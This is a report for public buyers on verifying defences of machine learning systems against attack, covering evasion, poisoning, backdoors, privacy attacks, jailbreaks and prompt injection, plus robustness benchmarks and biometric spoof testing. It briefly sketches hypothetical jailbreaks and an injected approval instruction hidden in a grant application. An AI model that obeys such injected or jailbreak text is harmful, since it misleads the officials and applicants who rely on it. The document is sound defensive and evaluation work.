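# Verifying defences against attacks on machine learning systems in public procurement

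## What are the attacks, and what does it mean to verify a defence?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. It matters in public procurement because public bodies now buy machine learning systems to check identities, sort applications, screen email and answer questions from the public. Some of the people who deal with these systems stand to gain by fooling them. To verify a supplier's claim that a product resists attack, a buyer has to know which attacks the claim covers and what evidence could support it.

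### How a model learns and answers

A machine learning system is built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The examples for a fraud detector might be past claims, each labelled "genuine" or "fraudulent". Once the developer deploys the model, people query it by sending an input and receiving an output. A classifier returns a label, often with a confidence score. A language model, the kind used in chatbots, returns text.

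An agent can also act, for instance by sending messages or changing records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two American security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools.

A trained model follows statistical patterns learned from data, not rules that someone wrote. These patterns are stored in the model's weights, and an engineer cannot read them like ordinary program code. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), traces the whole field to machine learning's statistical, data-based nature.

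### The attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. In the textbook case, a classifier mislabels a photograph because of alterations too small for a person to notice. The best-documented public-sector case is cruder and involves ID.me, a company whose face recognition several US state workforce agencies used to vet unemployment benefit claims. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes, or pictures and videos of somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues cite federal prosecutors as saying that a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

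In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, before delivery, so that the model later misbehaves. Crude poisoning lowers performance on all inputs, and ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Suppose a passport office buys a face matcher, and an outsider has doctored its training photographs so that anyone wearing a certain pair of earrings matches a certain identity. The matcher works normally on every other photograph, so its test scores look fine.

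Privacy attacks extract information about the training data from a deployed model. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, while reconstruction recovers the content of records. If a health authority gave the public access to a model trained on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, an employer could use membership inference to learn that a job applicant had been a patient there. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, because the information leaks through the model's answers afterwards.

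With enough queries, an attacker can also learn enough about a model to build a working imitation of it, an attack called model extraction. The owner loses a commercial secret, and the model becomes easier to attack, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. Researchers evaded ProofPoint's email protection by training an imitation and using what they learnt from it. In a hypothetical case, a fraud ring could use existing techniques to copy a tax authority's risk-scoring model and test false returns on the copy until one scored as harmless.

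Language models made two further attacks possible. The first is a jailbreak, a user's input that makes the model break the rules it was given. For example, a member of the public might get a city's housing chatbot to write a convincing fake eviction notice. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that correctly refused a forbidden word in plain English but accepted it when it was drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters.

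In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. For example, a grant applicant could hide a line in an application telling the assistant that summarises applications for a ministry to recommend approval. The user may have no part in the attack. NIST's taxonomy calls it "indirect" to distinguish it from attacks that the user types.

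The attacks differ in what the attacker must get hold of, which tells a buyer roughly where a defence has to sit.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Control of an input; sometimes repeated queries as well |
| Data poisoning | In training | Control of some training examples, with or without their labels |
| Backdoor | In training, then in use | Control of training data and of a later input, or of the training code |
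| Model poisoning | In training or in the supply chain | Control of the weights |
| Privacy attacks and model copying | In use | Queries |
| Jailbreak | In use | The user's side of the conversation |
| Prompt injection | In use | Any document, web page or message that the model reads |

The 2025 taxonomy divides systems into predictive and generative ones and gives the security of agents about a page. Its draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102), focuses on attacks on agentic systems and adds an index of them (NIST, 2026). The draft still classifies attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). NIST announced it on 9 November and invited comments until 18 December. Since the text may change, a contract that cites it should name the version.

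The draft also writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition had "AI". The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal departments and agencies to switch terms. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". So "SI" in a NIST document covers the ordinary systems that "AI" covered before, and a buyer looking for American guidance has to search for both terms.

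### Threat models and robustness claims

No known defence stops every attacker, so a claim that a system resists attack means little unless it specifies the kind of attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and evaluators judge the defence against that description.

The attacker's knowledge causes the most confusion. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and internal workings, while one with black-box access can only query it. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. The same terms describe a tester's access. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it to measure the worst case. Hiding the weights does not give much protection on its own. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than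 1,000 queries.

A threat model can also focus too narrowly on sophisticated attacks. One group of researchers looked at 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that someone had altered to get past it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation. A buyer whose threat model covered only tiny, mathematically optimised changes would have missed these attacks and the wigs at ID.me.

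A robustness claim states that a named system will keep a stated behaviour under the attacks described in a threat model, and it sets a numerical pass mark. An invented example is "Release 4.1 of the licence checker will keep the attack success rate at or below 2%, where the attacker is a forger who may alter the image freely, may submit each forgery ten times, and has no access to the weights."

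Even this is ambiguous, because the 2% could be a share of attempts or of forgeries, and the term "attack success rate" covers both. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a forger with ten attempts gets through with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A supplier could therefore correctly report 2% and a newspaper 18% for the same system.

The buyer has to set the pass mark, because NIST's taxonomy does not provide one. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on the use.

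### Four ways to verify a defence

To check a robustness claim, a buyer can test the system, ask for a proof, inspect how the supplier built or configured the system, or rely on a certificate.

Testing means attacking the system and counting how often the attack works. A successful attack disproves the claim. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence in its favour, because they cover only what the testers tried, and the research record is discouraging. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Vassilev and colleagues, who recount both episodes, say that defences are often published after tests against weak attackers, then defeated by stronger ones. When judging a test, it therefore helps to know who carried it out and how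 hard they tried. Backdoors are especially difficult to test for, because a tester who does not know the trigger may never present it.

A proof covers every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of yet. For a classifier, the limit is usually a certified radius, the size of input change within which the answer provably stays the same. One method, randomised smoothing, has the classifier judge many copies of an input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, provably no small change to the input could alter it. The guarantee holds only for some inputs and doesn't cover changes beyond the radius, such as a person putting on a wig. The method also reduces accuracy. Formal verification, which analyses the network by logical methods, needs so much computation that it scales poorly to large models.

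Most defences have no proof of security, and developers adopt them because they seem to work. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where security often rests on formal proof under stated conditions. They note that recent theoretical results tend to set limits on what common defences can do. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. This is a reason not to treat any single check at delivery as final.

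Inspection means examining how the supplier made the system and how it is set up, including where the training data came from, who could alter that data, whether the delivered file is the one the developer released, and what an agent has permission to do. It suits attacks that testing handles badly, such as targeted poisoning, which corrupts the model's answers in a few chosen cases. Vassilev and colleagues suggest mostly measures of this kind against targeted poisoning, for example access controls and checkable records of a dataset's origin.

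How much an inspection shows depends on what the inspector examines. A supplier's record of cleaning its training data shows that the cleaning took place, but not whether it removed the poison. A permission setting can be much stronger evidence. If the software around an assistant prevents it from sending email, no injected instruction can make it send any, even if it deceives the model. Inspecting the model's weights is the least conclusive, because without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

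A certificate records a test, proof or inspection by someone else, which the buyer accepts in place of its own. It saves each buyer from repeating the work, and an outside assessor may have better access and more skill. But it shows only that the assessor checked a specified product or process against specified requirements on a given date. The supplier may now be offering a later release, the assessor's threat model may be narrower than the buyer's, and the certificate may cover the supplier's management procedures but not the product. An assessor also cannot certify something that nobody knows how to establish. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger wrote of the European Union's draft AI Act that, for many popular algorithms, it was unclear how anyone could guarantee the security it required.

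### The buyer's position

A buyer can use these methods at several stages of a public purchase. The specification sets out what the buyer needs and should include the threat model. The buyer then evaluates bids against published criteria. At acceptance, after the contract is awarded, it checks the delivered system and decides whether to take it. Contract management covers the rest of the system's life, including updates, incidents and renewed tests. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) divide the process slightly differently, into planning, publication, selection and award, and implementation with ongoing management, so acceptance falls within the last stage.

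The law constrains the middle of this sequence most tightly. Under section 23 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, award criteria must relate to the subject of the contract, be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", and be a proportionate means of assessing tenders. The authority must also describe how it will assess tenders against them. The UK government's training material for purchasing staff, *module 7 assessment and award of contracts*, sets out the same conditions. They are meant to keep the process fair to bidders. If two evaluators can read a criterion differently, the authority can favour whom it likes and a losing bidder has no way to show it. "Robust against adversarial attack" is open to such differing readings unless the criterion also specifies a threat model and a pass mark.

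This is in some tension with the 2020 guidelines' advice to prefer a clear problem statement to a detailed specification. A buyer can reconcile the two by specifying exactly what the attack is and how the system must behave under it, and letting bidders choose the defence.

Access is the harder problem. Kieseberg and colleagues expected many developers to rely on models that others had trained, or on complete black-box services reached through a programming interface, sometimes without realising that these contained AI. In such a chain, the public body has a contract with a supplier, the supplier has one with the model's developer, and possibly only the developer can see the weights or the training data. The supplier then cannot provide them, and a clause demanding white-box testing may attract no bids. The UK guidelines advise departments to avoid "black box" algorithms, meaning ones whose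 results the department's own staff cannot understand, but a department that wants a hosted language model would find that advice hard to follow. Any audit limited to query access can also find less, whoever conducts it.

At the bidding stage, such a buyer can do little more than ask questions. Kieseberg and colleagues wrote a set of questions for procurement, covering who controls the data and the model, how patching works, and whether the supplier has a contact person who can answer competently. They present the set only as triage, which can weed out unsuitable products but cannot determine whether a system is safe.

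The developer of a hosted model can still change it after the buyer has accepted it, and the buyer's test results then describe a system that is no longer running. The UK government guidelines call for "lifespan testing, not a one-time decision". A buyer can do this only if the contract gives it the right to repeat the tests and to be told about changes before they take effect.

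## Can a buyer test whether a classifier resists manipulated inputs?

A buyer can measure how well a classifier resists manipulated inputs, and most of the software for doing so is free. The result is only an upper limit on the classifier's resistance, because a better attack may lower the figure. Most published results concern tiny changes to digital photographs, which few attackers of a public system would bother to make.

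### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answer for each attacked input. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the method out as one optimisation problem inside another:

> min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

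Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, and f(x + δ; θ) is the model's answer for the changed image. The loss L is a number that grows as the answer gets further from y. S represents the threat model as the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common image test, S contains every change that moves no colour value by more than 8/255. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as levels from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each one by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

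The inner maximisation is the attack. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a small random change to the image, calculates which way to adjust each colour value to raise the loss, takes a short step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss that the attack raised. The two alternate throughout training, so each attack targets the latest version of the model.

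These extra attacks take computing time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal step. Their best model also needed 300 million computer-generated images to learn CIFAR-10, a standard task of sorting tiny photographs into ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that robust training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

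The defence also makes the model less accurate on unattacked inputs. Papers on robust models rarely report the same model's accuracy without the defence, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up that figure for 184 of 186 robust models. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unattacked images than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 7.6 points, though Bunzel had to compare more than half of those models with ordinary models of a similar design, not the same one.

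Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, whether or not anyone attacks it. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's list averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack, where an undefended model gets almost everything wrong. If every error does equal harm, the defence is therefore worthwhile only when attackers send at least about 15% of all inputs. Few public services face a share that high, so adversarial training is usually justified only if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. That may well be true of a fraudulent payment and is less likely for a misfiled letter. To work this out, the buyer needs the supplier's accuracy figures both with and without attack.

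### Why a test gives only an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right when each is attacked within a stated limit. To know it exactly, a tester would have to find the most harmful permitted change for every image. An attack finds only some of the harmful changes, and whenever it misses one, the tester counts the image as safe. Apart from the luck of which images are in the sample, the measured figure can therefore be too high but not too low. (A mathematical proof, such as a certified radius, errs in the other direction.)

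A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the attack used, even among respected methods. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, checked the scores of four robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images. A ResNet-101 classified 46.5% correctly under a 100-step PGD attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger bundle of attacks. The accuracy of the best model, a Swin-L, fell from 63.9% to 62.3%.

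The errors were much larger in the field's early years. Many defences worked, by accident or design, against one style of attack. PGD and related attacks follow the gradient, the slope that indicates which change to the image raises the loss. A defence that flattens or scrambles this slope gives these attacks no useful direction to follow, but the harmful images still exist. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past several such defences by replacing the scrambled slope with an approximation. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had also passed their designers' tests.

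The public leaderboard RobustBench includes defences that failed under testing. Four from 2019 and 2020, two of them presented at leading conferences, classify 89% to 94% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but their robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. A fifth, from 2020, had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but only 7.4% when an evaluator restarted the attacks from many different points.

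### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack was a response to this record. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester cannot weaken them through careless tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) bases its leaderboard on AutoAttack because evaluations were often wrong, usually by overstating a defence's robustness.

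Developers can design a defence to do well on a standard test, so RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. These take much longer and nobody can standardise them, since each has to fit one defence. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score beside its best-known score, which is the lowest anyone has obtained, and ranks models by the best-known score.

That rule determines which CIFAR-10 model ranks first. With a defence called MeanSparse added, Bartoldson and colleagues' model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, up from 73.71% without it. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then cut the modified model's score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Bunzel, who used only AutoAttack scores, still counts it as the most robust. A supplier could honestly quote either 75.28% or 73.10% for the modified model.

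The table gives the best results for each dataset, with an undefended model for comparison.

| Dataset and limit | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.8% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' best | 93.7% | 73.7% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse on Swin-L, top of the leaderboard | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
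| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues' largest | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The ImageNet scores come from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse's 62.1% is probably slightly too high, since its CIFAR-10 score fell by two to three points when evaluators attacked it specifically. Wang and colleagues got their higher score by training a model with a billion weights on more than a billion web images, using about twelve times as much computing as the previous record holder.

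These results are much better than the 44% that Madry and colleagues' model gets on CIFAR-10, but progress has slowed. The newest model that Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call even small-change robustness largely unsolved after a decade of research, and say that the field has moved on to language models, where both attacks and success are harder to define. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that CIFAR-10 scores would level off near 90% however much computing developers used. In a small study, they found that people also reached only about 90%, because some attacked images look like something else even to people. A contract that requires 100% robust accuracy on such a test therefore sets a standard that people don't meet either.

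A more common problem in procurement is that a leaderboard score applies only to the model weights and photographs that were tested. A supplier that adapts a top-ranked model to read parking permits has a new model, whose robust accuracy must be measured on permits. If a supplier has done nothing about evasion, its model will probably fail completely. In its comparison of test protocols, *Beyond Accuracy* found in 2025 that nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. A strict robustness requirement may therefore rule out most products on the market, which a buyer would want to know before publishing the tender.

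Sample size also affects how precise a score is. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for the Swin-L model on 1,000 images, whereas Wang and colleagues list it at 59.6% on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. The difference need not mean that either test was faulty. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move a score near 60% by about three points either way, which is more than the gap between many rival products.

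### Do attackers make small pixel changes?

Whether the pixel test fits a threat model depends largely on who produces the image file. If applicants upload scans or photographs, an attacker controls every pixel and can make the same changes as AutoAttack. If the authority's own camera takes the picture, the attacker can only alter the scene, and the camera's noise, angle and lighting may wipe out a change of a few colour levels.

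Researchers have fooled image recognition systems by altering the scene. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for somebody else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Another attack, ShapeShifter, targeted object detectors, which are harder to fool because they look for objects in many overlapping boxes at different scales. Designers optimise such attacks over many simulated angles and distances so that they work in real conditions. A sticker also breaks the rules of the pixel test, because it changes a small area completely and the rest of the image not at all.

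Malware detectors differ even more from the benchmark. An attacker who alters a program has to keep it working, which rules out most of the changes that would otherwise fool the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues cite two groups who found that methods developed for images produce unworkable examples when applied to network traffic and similar data. Others have built working Android malware that evades detection, and one universal evasion worked against a commercial Cylance product. For these systems, a limit of 8/255 has no meaning, and a tester has to attack with files that still run.

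Researchers disagree about whether the benchmark is too harsh or too lenient. Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that it is too harsh. They found that at a perturbation limit of 8/255, AutoAttack alters images so much that even simple detection software catches nearly all of them, and that a real attack would therefore fail. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, which is a reason not to rely on a detector.

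The evidence that the test is too lenient seems stronger. Rando and colleagues treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Scores also drop when the type of change differs from the one used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against small changes to every pixel. It kept 70.4% accuracy when the limit applied to the overall size of the change, but only 46.7% when the attacker could concentrate the change on a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a broader trial, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack in each case, the models did worse than random guessing.

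In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a test with no pixel limit. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Other participants' majority choice predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time. Each of the four models did so about 50% of the time, but the two models in each pair always gave opposite answers, so their scores had to average 50%. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, against 81.3% agreement between one person and another. So there are clear pictures that people can sort but robust classifiers often can't, and the researchers found them using only the models' outputs.

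### GARD and Armory

The largest public effort to build test tools for this problem was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2019. Its most useful product for a buyer is Armory, an open-source platform that runs a chosen attack against a chosen model and defence, and records the settings so others can repeat the test. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that IBM started. GARD's contributors also released APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, which lets a tester try physical attacks on an object detector without printing patches.

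A public authority could run these tools, but probably not with its purchasing staff. Someone has to write code that connects the supplier's model to the platform, choose attacks that fit the threat model, and notice when an attack has failed for a technical reason. A machine learning engineer with a suitable computer can do this if the supplier hands over the model. With a hosted service, the engineer can run only the attacks that rely on queries alone, not the gradient-based ones. APRICOT's patches target particular detectors, so a patch designed for a product may still fool it even if it resists APRICOT's.

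RobustBench is simpler to use. A tester can load a listed model and its test images with a few lines of code. Testers who have the weights of another image classifier can run AutoAttack on it too. None of these tools sets a pass mark.

### A sample requirement

Suppose a regional government wants a classifier to sort photographs of storm-damaged homes into "light", "serious" and "destroyed", so that it can pay emergency relief quickly. Claimants take and upload the pictures themselves. A dishonest claimant wants a higher rating and can alter either the file or the scene. The technical part of the contract might read as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

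1. The authority will select 2,000 photographs that the supplier has never had. Release 3.0 shall classify at least 92% of them correctly.
2. An independent tester with access to the weights shall attack each photograph, changing no colour value by more than 4/255. Release 3.0 shall still classify at least 70% of the 2,000 correctly. The tester shall use AutoAttack and at least one attack designed against the supplier's own defence, and shall count a photograph as wrong if any attack succeeds.
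3. The tester shall take 200 photographs of lightly damaged homes with printed patterns in view, none covering more than 5% of the picture. Release 3.0 shall rate at most ten of the 200 as "serious" or "destroyed".
4. The supplier shall report the accuracy of the same model on the same 2,000 photographs without its defence.
5. If anyone publishes a stronger attack during the contract, the authority may repeat the second test, and the new result replaces the old one.

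The authority would have to set the real figures using trial results and the cost of a false rating. It would also need other checks, because a claimant could submit an unaltered picture of somebody else's ruined house.

With query access alone, the authority can check the first item completely by submitting photographs and counting the results. It can also check the third, although a tester with the weights could design more effective patterns. It has to take the fourth on trust unless the supplier also provides the undefended version.

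The lack of access limits testing under the second item. The tester can still run Square Attack if the service returns confidence scores, and slower methods if it returns only labels. At up to 1,000 queries per photograph, the test could require two million queries, which a hosted service may block or charge for unless the contract allows them. The tester would also need the supplier to describe the defence before designing an attack against it. If these attacks push accuracy below 70%, the product has failed and the tester does not need the weights. If accuracy stays above 70%, the authority has only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, which a white-box test could lower by an unknown amount. The same applies to any repeat test under the fifth item.

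## What does the testing of biometric systems against spoofing show?

Public bodies already buy remote identity services, a kind of machine learning system, with a pass mark for resistance to attack. These services compare a face on a phone camera with the photograph on a document, and American and European rules require suppliers to test whether a spoof can fool them. The tests give useful results for attacks that the laboratories know about, but they don't show how well a service would resist new ones.

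### Three ways to spoof a face check

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something fake in front of the sensor, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video playing on a tablet. The masks at ID.me are an example. Some attackers want to impersonate a particular person, while others only want to avoid recognition, for example by a watchlist. Suppliers call the defence "presentation attack detection" or "liveness detection".

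In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera by feeding a false image or video into the connection between the camera and the software that checks the face. Attackers can inject a deepfake this way or show it to the camera on a tablet, but a good detector detects the tablet's screen. According to *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, this success pushes attackers to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat on a large scale, because nobody has to stand in front of a lens.

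A morph is a single photograph blended from two people's faces. If a passport office prints it in a passport, both people may be able to travel on the same genuine document. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that a border guard will probably see a resemblance to either traveller, and that face recognition software will also match both. The fraud happens when the applicant submits the photograph, long before any border check.

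### How laboratories measure spoof detection

Laboratories work from *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC that is usually cited by its number, 30107-3. It groups attacks into "species", meaning fakes made by the same method but copying different people. Silicone masks made to two different recipes, for example, would be two species.

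The tester chooses species of fake to suit the attacker the buyer worries about. The standard rates an attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation as "attack potential". For security evaluations, it recommends assuming that the attacker always uses the best fake available, since nobody has a reliable model of how skilled attackers are.

The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of species, and the precision of each result depends on how many fakes and people the tester uses. The standard leaves much of this to the tester, although a companion part for mobile devices, ISO/IEC 30107-4, recommends numbers for some requirements. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical group that works on biometric security evaluation, complained to NIST that the 2017 edition of 30107-3 mainly defined what to report and gave little guidance on how to test. Two reports that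 cite 30107-3 may therefore describe very different amounts of work, so a buyer should ask which species the laboratory used and how often it tried each one.

Four error rates matter most to a buyer:

- **APCER**, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks of one species that the spoof detector takes for genuine.
- **BPCER**, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks.
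- **IAPAR**, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the whole system accepts, after both spoof detection and face comparison.
- **RIAPAR**, the relative version of IAPAR, adds the false reject rate, which is the share of genuine users whom the whole system turns away.

Suppose a pensions agency commissions a test of a remote face check, with these invented results:

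| Species | Attempts | Passed the spoof detector | Accepted by the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Video on a tablet | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 24 | 15 |

The APCER is 0% for photographs, 4% for tablets and 24% for masks. The IAPAR is also 0% for photographs, but it is lower for tablets (2%) and masks (15%) because the face comparison rejects some fakes that the spoof detector missed. The laboratory also has genuine users make 500 attempts. The spoof detector wrongly flags 15 of them, a BPCER of 3%, and the face comparison rejects another five, so the false reject rate is 4%. For masks, the RIAPAR is 15% + 4% = 19%.

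The standard rates each species separately because an attacker who learns that masks work will use masks. A supplier might prefer to report the overall rate, which is only 5.7% (17 of 300 attacks accepted). ISO/IEC illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems. One detects nine species every time and never detects the tenth, while the other detects 85% of each. The first has the better average, at 90%, but is worse for security unless something else keeps attackers from using the tenth species.

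### NIST's test of spoof detectors

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a large public comparison of spoof detectors, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack presentations of nine types and 21,000 genuine ones. The images stayed on NIST's computers, so developers could not train on them. All the algorithms were passive software, which judges a finished image or video without asking the user to do anything.

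A detector scores each image, and its operator chooses the threshold above which an image counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine people. To compare algorithms fairly, Ngan and colleagues set each one to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images as attacks and measured the share of attacks it missed. The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved on still images. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, which in this test means hiding one's own identity.

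| Attack type | Best miss rate, impersonation | Best miss rate, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0.0% | 5% |
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |

Error rates vary much more between attack types than a single headline figure would suggest. They also rose for every algorithm when the picture was cropped to remove the edge of the tablet and the attacker's hands, which suggests that the detectors partly rely on those cues. No algorithm was best against every type of attack, so a product that does best against masks may do badly against another type. For Type 4, setting the threshold so that the best algorithm missed only 1% of impersonation attacks meant that it also rejected 20% of genuine images.

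Ngan and colleagues named only the attack types that several developers could detect well. They kept the others secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test. This secrecy makes the results more trustworthy. It also makes them less useful to a buyer, who can see that an attack called Type 4 often works but not what the attack is.

Combining the scores of four of the better algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every impersonation type, and many algorithms did better with video than with a still image. A buyer could reasonably ask bidders about both. The study didn't cover injection, special sensors, or checks that ask the user to blink or turn their head, so its figures are of little use for judging products that depend on those.

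The US Department of Homeland Security has tested anti-spoofing products in operational conditions, with a limit of 3% on the share of genuine users they could flag as attacks. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one company's passive software caught every spoof and stayed within the limit on more than one device. The department published the results without naming the suppliers, and this company then identified itself. Suppliers with poor results have no reason to identify themselves, so a buyer has to ask each bidder for its results.

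### Morphed passport photographs

Morph detection is less mature, and its test results show most clearly what happens when an attack is new. NIST has tested it since 2018. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors working from a single photograph generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own software.

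Single-photograph detectors have improved greatly since then, but only on familiar morphs. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best detected up to 100% of morphs, again with 1% false alarms, when the developer had trained the detector on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection can fall well below 40%. A supplier that tests its detector with the software it trained on can therefore honestly report a near-perfect score that is a poor guide to how the detector would perform at a passport office.

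Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a border gate. Their results are steadier because they look more for differences in identity than for traces left by the software. The best detectors catch between 72% and 90%. However, an office handling a first application may have no trusted second photograph.

Ngan said in May 2026 that a leading differential detector catches about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Suppose an office checks 10,000 photographs a day and ten are morphs. The detector would catch about seven, and staff would also have to investigate about 100 innocent applicants. The real proportion of morphs is unknown, as Ngan and Grother acknowledge, so an office cannot work out in advance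 whether the effort is worthwhile. NIST's public leaderboard, *FATE MORPH*, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, staff would investigate about 30 innocent applicants instead of 100, but the detector would miss more morphs.

Ngan showed that leading face recognition products became much more accurate over seven years, but their resistance to morphs improved little, if at all. She recommends preventing applicants from submitting edited photographs. An office that takes every photograph itself removes most of the opportunity to submit one, and a buyer can verify that arrangement by inspection, without relying on a detector.

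### What the rules require

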